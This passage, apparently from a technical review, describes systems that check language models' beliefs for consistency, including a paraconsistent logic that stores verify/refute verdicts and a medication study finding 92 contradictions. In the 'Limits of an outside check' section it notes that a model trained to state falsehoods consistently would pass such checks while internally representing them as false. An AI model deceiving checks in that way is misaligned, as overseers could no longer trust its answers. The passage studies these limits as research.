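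The records agreed with this test 68 percent of the time for decisions that two names meant the same thing, but only 33 percent for summaries of several sentences. When the summaries' records were wrong, they kept material that should have been removed. This is isolation in the database, because the source disappears but the conclusions drawn from it remain. Listing evidence separately for each sentence raised agreement for summaries to 100 percent. A second test, which removed every claim that used a particular type of relation, gave similar results, with agreement of 85 percent for name decisions, 36 percent for summaries and 88 percent for summaries with evidence listed by sentence. The deletions affected only 7 summaries in one test and 25 in the other, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

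Rebuilding the database from the remaining papers would not show what the retractions had changed, because the database also varies from one build to the next. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, nearly five times the 6,248 that differed when Choudhary left out the retracted papers.

### A language model inside a paraconsistent logic

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps contradictions. A language model assigns truth values to the logic's basic statements, such as "Valium is a sedative", and an ordinary program does all the reasoning.

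The program prompts the model twice about each basic statement, once to verify it and once to refute it. The answers form a pair:

| Can verify | Can refute | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | A glut |
| No | No | A gap, where the model has no verdict |

When asked whether America was discovered in 1492, one model could neither verify nor refute the claim, because the answer depends on whether earlier arrivals count. The program repeats each prompt several times and permanently stores the majority answer, so a statement's value can't change during a proof.

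Simple rules then give the values of longer statements. Negation swaps the two entries in a pair. "A and B" counts as verified if both parts do, and as refuted if either part does. A glut therefore doesn't make an unrelated statement true.

Allen and colleagues prove that their system is sound, meaning that anything the program proves from some premises follows from them in this logic, and complete, meaning that the program can prove everything that follows. The argument is short because, once the program has stored the model's answers, they form a table with a pair for each basic statement, and the logic's existing theorems cover every possible table.

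These theorems do not guarantee that the table is right. They would hold even if someone had filled it in at random. Allen and colleagues state that the results concern how the program handles the values, "not the quality of the valuations themselves".

They tested that quality separately on two sets of 400 question-and-answer pairs, with six models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using both prompts improved the models' average score by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a single true-or-false prompt. But the two-prompt score covers only the 50 to 59 percent of pairs on which the models reached a definite verdict. If the pairs left out were mainly the hard ones, part of the gain comes from scoring the two-prompt method on easier questions.

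About 30 percent of the pairs were gluts. Allen and colleagues regard these as real inconsistencies in what the models have learned. But the prompts may cause some of them, because one version of the refutation prompt tells the model to argue against the answer. A model that is good at arguing either side would produce gluts even on subjects it knows well.

### The medication study

Allen and colleagues demonstrated the system with 28 general rules about medicines, such as "all benzodiazepines are sedatives", and 200 facts about particular drugs. The program applied the rules to the facts and inferred 712 more statements. It then prompted GPT-4o three times to verify each inferred statement and three times to refute it, which took 4,272 calls.

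The system found 92 gluts:

| Inferred statement | Gluts |
|---|---|
| An opioid is not addictive | 25 |
| An antipsychotic has no effect on metabolism | 15 |
| A beta-blocker is safe for people with asthma | 11 |
| A benzodiazepine is not addictive | 11 |
| Others, such as that a fluoroquinolone antibiotic is safe for children | 30 |

Allen and colleagues call these medically significant errors. They had deliberately put false rules in the database, so they knew which conclusions to expect, and GPT-4o refuted those conclusions. They don't report whether clinicians graded the 92 gluts or how many false conclusions GPT-4o failed to refute. The study shows that the method can catch well-known errors, but it doesn't measure how often the method would catch obscure ones.

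The gluts are also conflicts between the database and the model. For example, GPT-4o refuted the inferred claim that Valium is not addictive, but it did not contradict itself. If it had accepted that false claim, the system would have recorded agreement.

The contradictions did not cause an explosion. The program's final check found that all 940 statements could be true together in this logic, which was certain in advance because the logic permits gluts. In classical logic, 92 contradictions would have made that impossible. The step that inferred the 712 statements would not have exploded under classical rules either, since it applies only rules of the form "every P is Q" and never uses disjunctive syllogism. Allen and colleagues leave a direct comparison with a classical reasoner to future work.

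### One opioid in both systems

Suppose both systems receive the judgments from the worked example: the drug is an opioid, such opioids are addictive, and this drug is not addictive. REFLEX changes the last judgment and answers that the drug is addictive. A pharmacist can print the label at once and see which statements support the answer. But with slightly different confidences, REFLEX would have made a different repair, and the answer doesn't show how close the decision was.

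The paraconsistent system infers that the drug is addictive, keeps the statement that it is not, and reports a glut. The pharmacist learns what the conflict is about but still has to phone the manufacturer to resolve it.

Meanwhile the system continues to reason from both sides of the contradiction. If one rule puts a warning on every addictive drug and another marks every non-addictive drug as safe for long-term use, the system concludes that this drug both needs a warning and is safe for long-term use. The contradiction spreads to whatever the rules connect to addiction, though not to the opening hours. Allen and colleagues answer that the program can identify which conclusions depend on a glut, so other software can treat them with caution. A developer would have to make sure that the other software does so, especially if an agent acts on the conclusions automatically.

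This suggests using the two approaches for different decisions. A chatbot that must answer a trivia question can make the smallest repair that removes the contradiction. For a warning label, it seems better to report the conflict, since a wrong choice could harm a patient and someone can usually check.

### Limits of an outside check

Both systems check only what the model states. A model trained to give false answers consistently would pass, even if a truth probe showed that it still represented those answers as false. Kassner and colleagues define belief as answering "yes" when asked whether something is true, and suggest that a stricter definition could also require the same answer to paraphrases and implications. They present the chain of statements behind an answer as a faithful account of how the whole system reached it, not of how the model reasons internally. In a letter to the journal's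 editors, Allen and colleagues go further and treat the model as a summary of how people use language, one that needs no beliefs of its own. These limits on the designers' claims are reasonable, but they offer little reassurance about how the model will behave when nobody is questioning it.

Extraction can also miss things. Kassner and colleagues found that the graph lacked a necessary rule in about 30 percent of the 50 wrong REFLEX answers they examined. When a question asked which organ a person can't survive losing, REFLEX chose a lung because no rule stated that people have two. The paraconsistent system depends on the wording of the formulas it gives the model. "Nonaddictive(valium)" is clear, but a drug called "compound7" would produce a gap. Allen and colleagues recommend plain names and suggest retrieving documents to give the model evidence it lacks. Salla and colleagues found that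 their system translated answers into logic correctly in 91 to 95 percent of the cases they checked, and that failed translations led to "unknown" instead of a false claim of consistency. None of this helps when the program never asks about a relevant belief.

Calls to the model take up most of the running time. REFLEX's solver takes less than a millisecond per question, but each call to the model takes about two seconds, so building a graph takes about ten seconds if the calls run in parallel and several minutes if they don't. The medication study took 760 seconds, of which applying the rules took 0.006. Allen and colleagues estimate that 50 parallel calls would cut the study's longest phase from 463 seconds to under ten, and that databases of 10,000 to 100,000 statements are feasible. A language model has learned far more than that, so a program can check only the part relevant to a particular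 question or database.

Finally, these systems leave the model itself inconsistent. Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping one graph across many questions, and eventually using the repaired beliefs to finetune or edit the model. But whenever the solver flips a label, the new label contradicts the model's own answer, so finetuning on the corrected answers alone could cause the same misalignment as other training on answers a model disbelieves. The danger may be smaller here because the solver tends to flip weakly held beliefs.

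Allen and colleagues do not regard gluts as errors to repair. Their program can discard a stored answer and prompt the model again when new evidence arrives, and they mention truth maintenance as a possible addition. Tolerating gluts works as long as every answer passes through the program. If the clinic also uses the model to draft emails to patients, those emails may still contradict the label.
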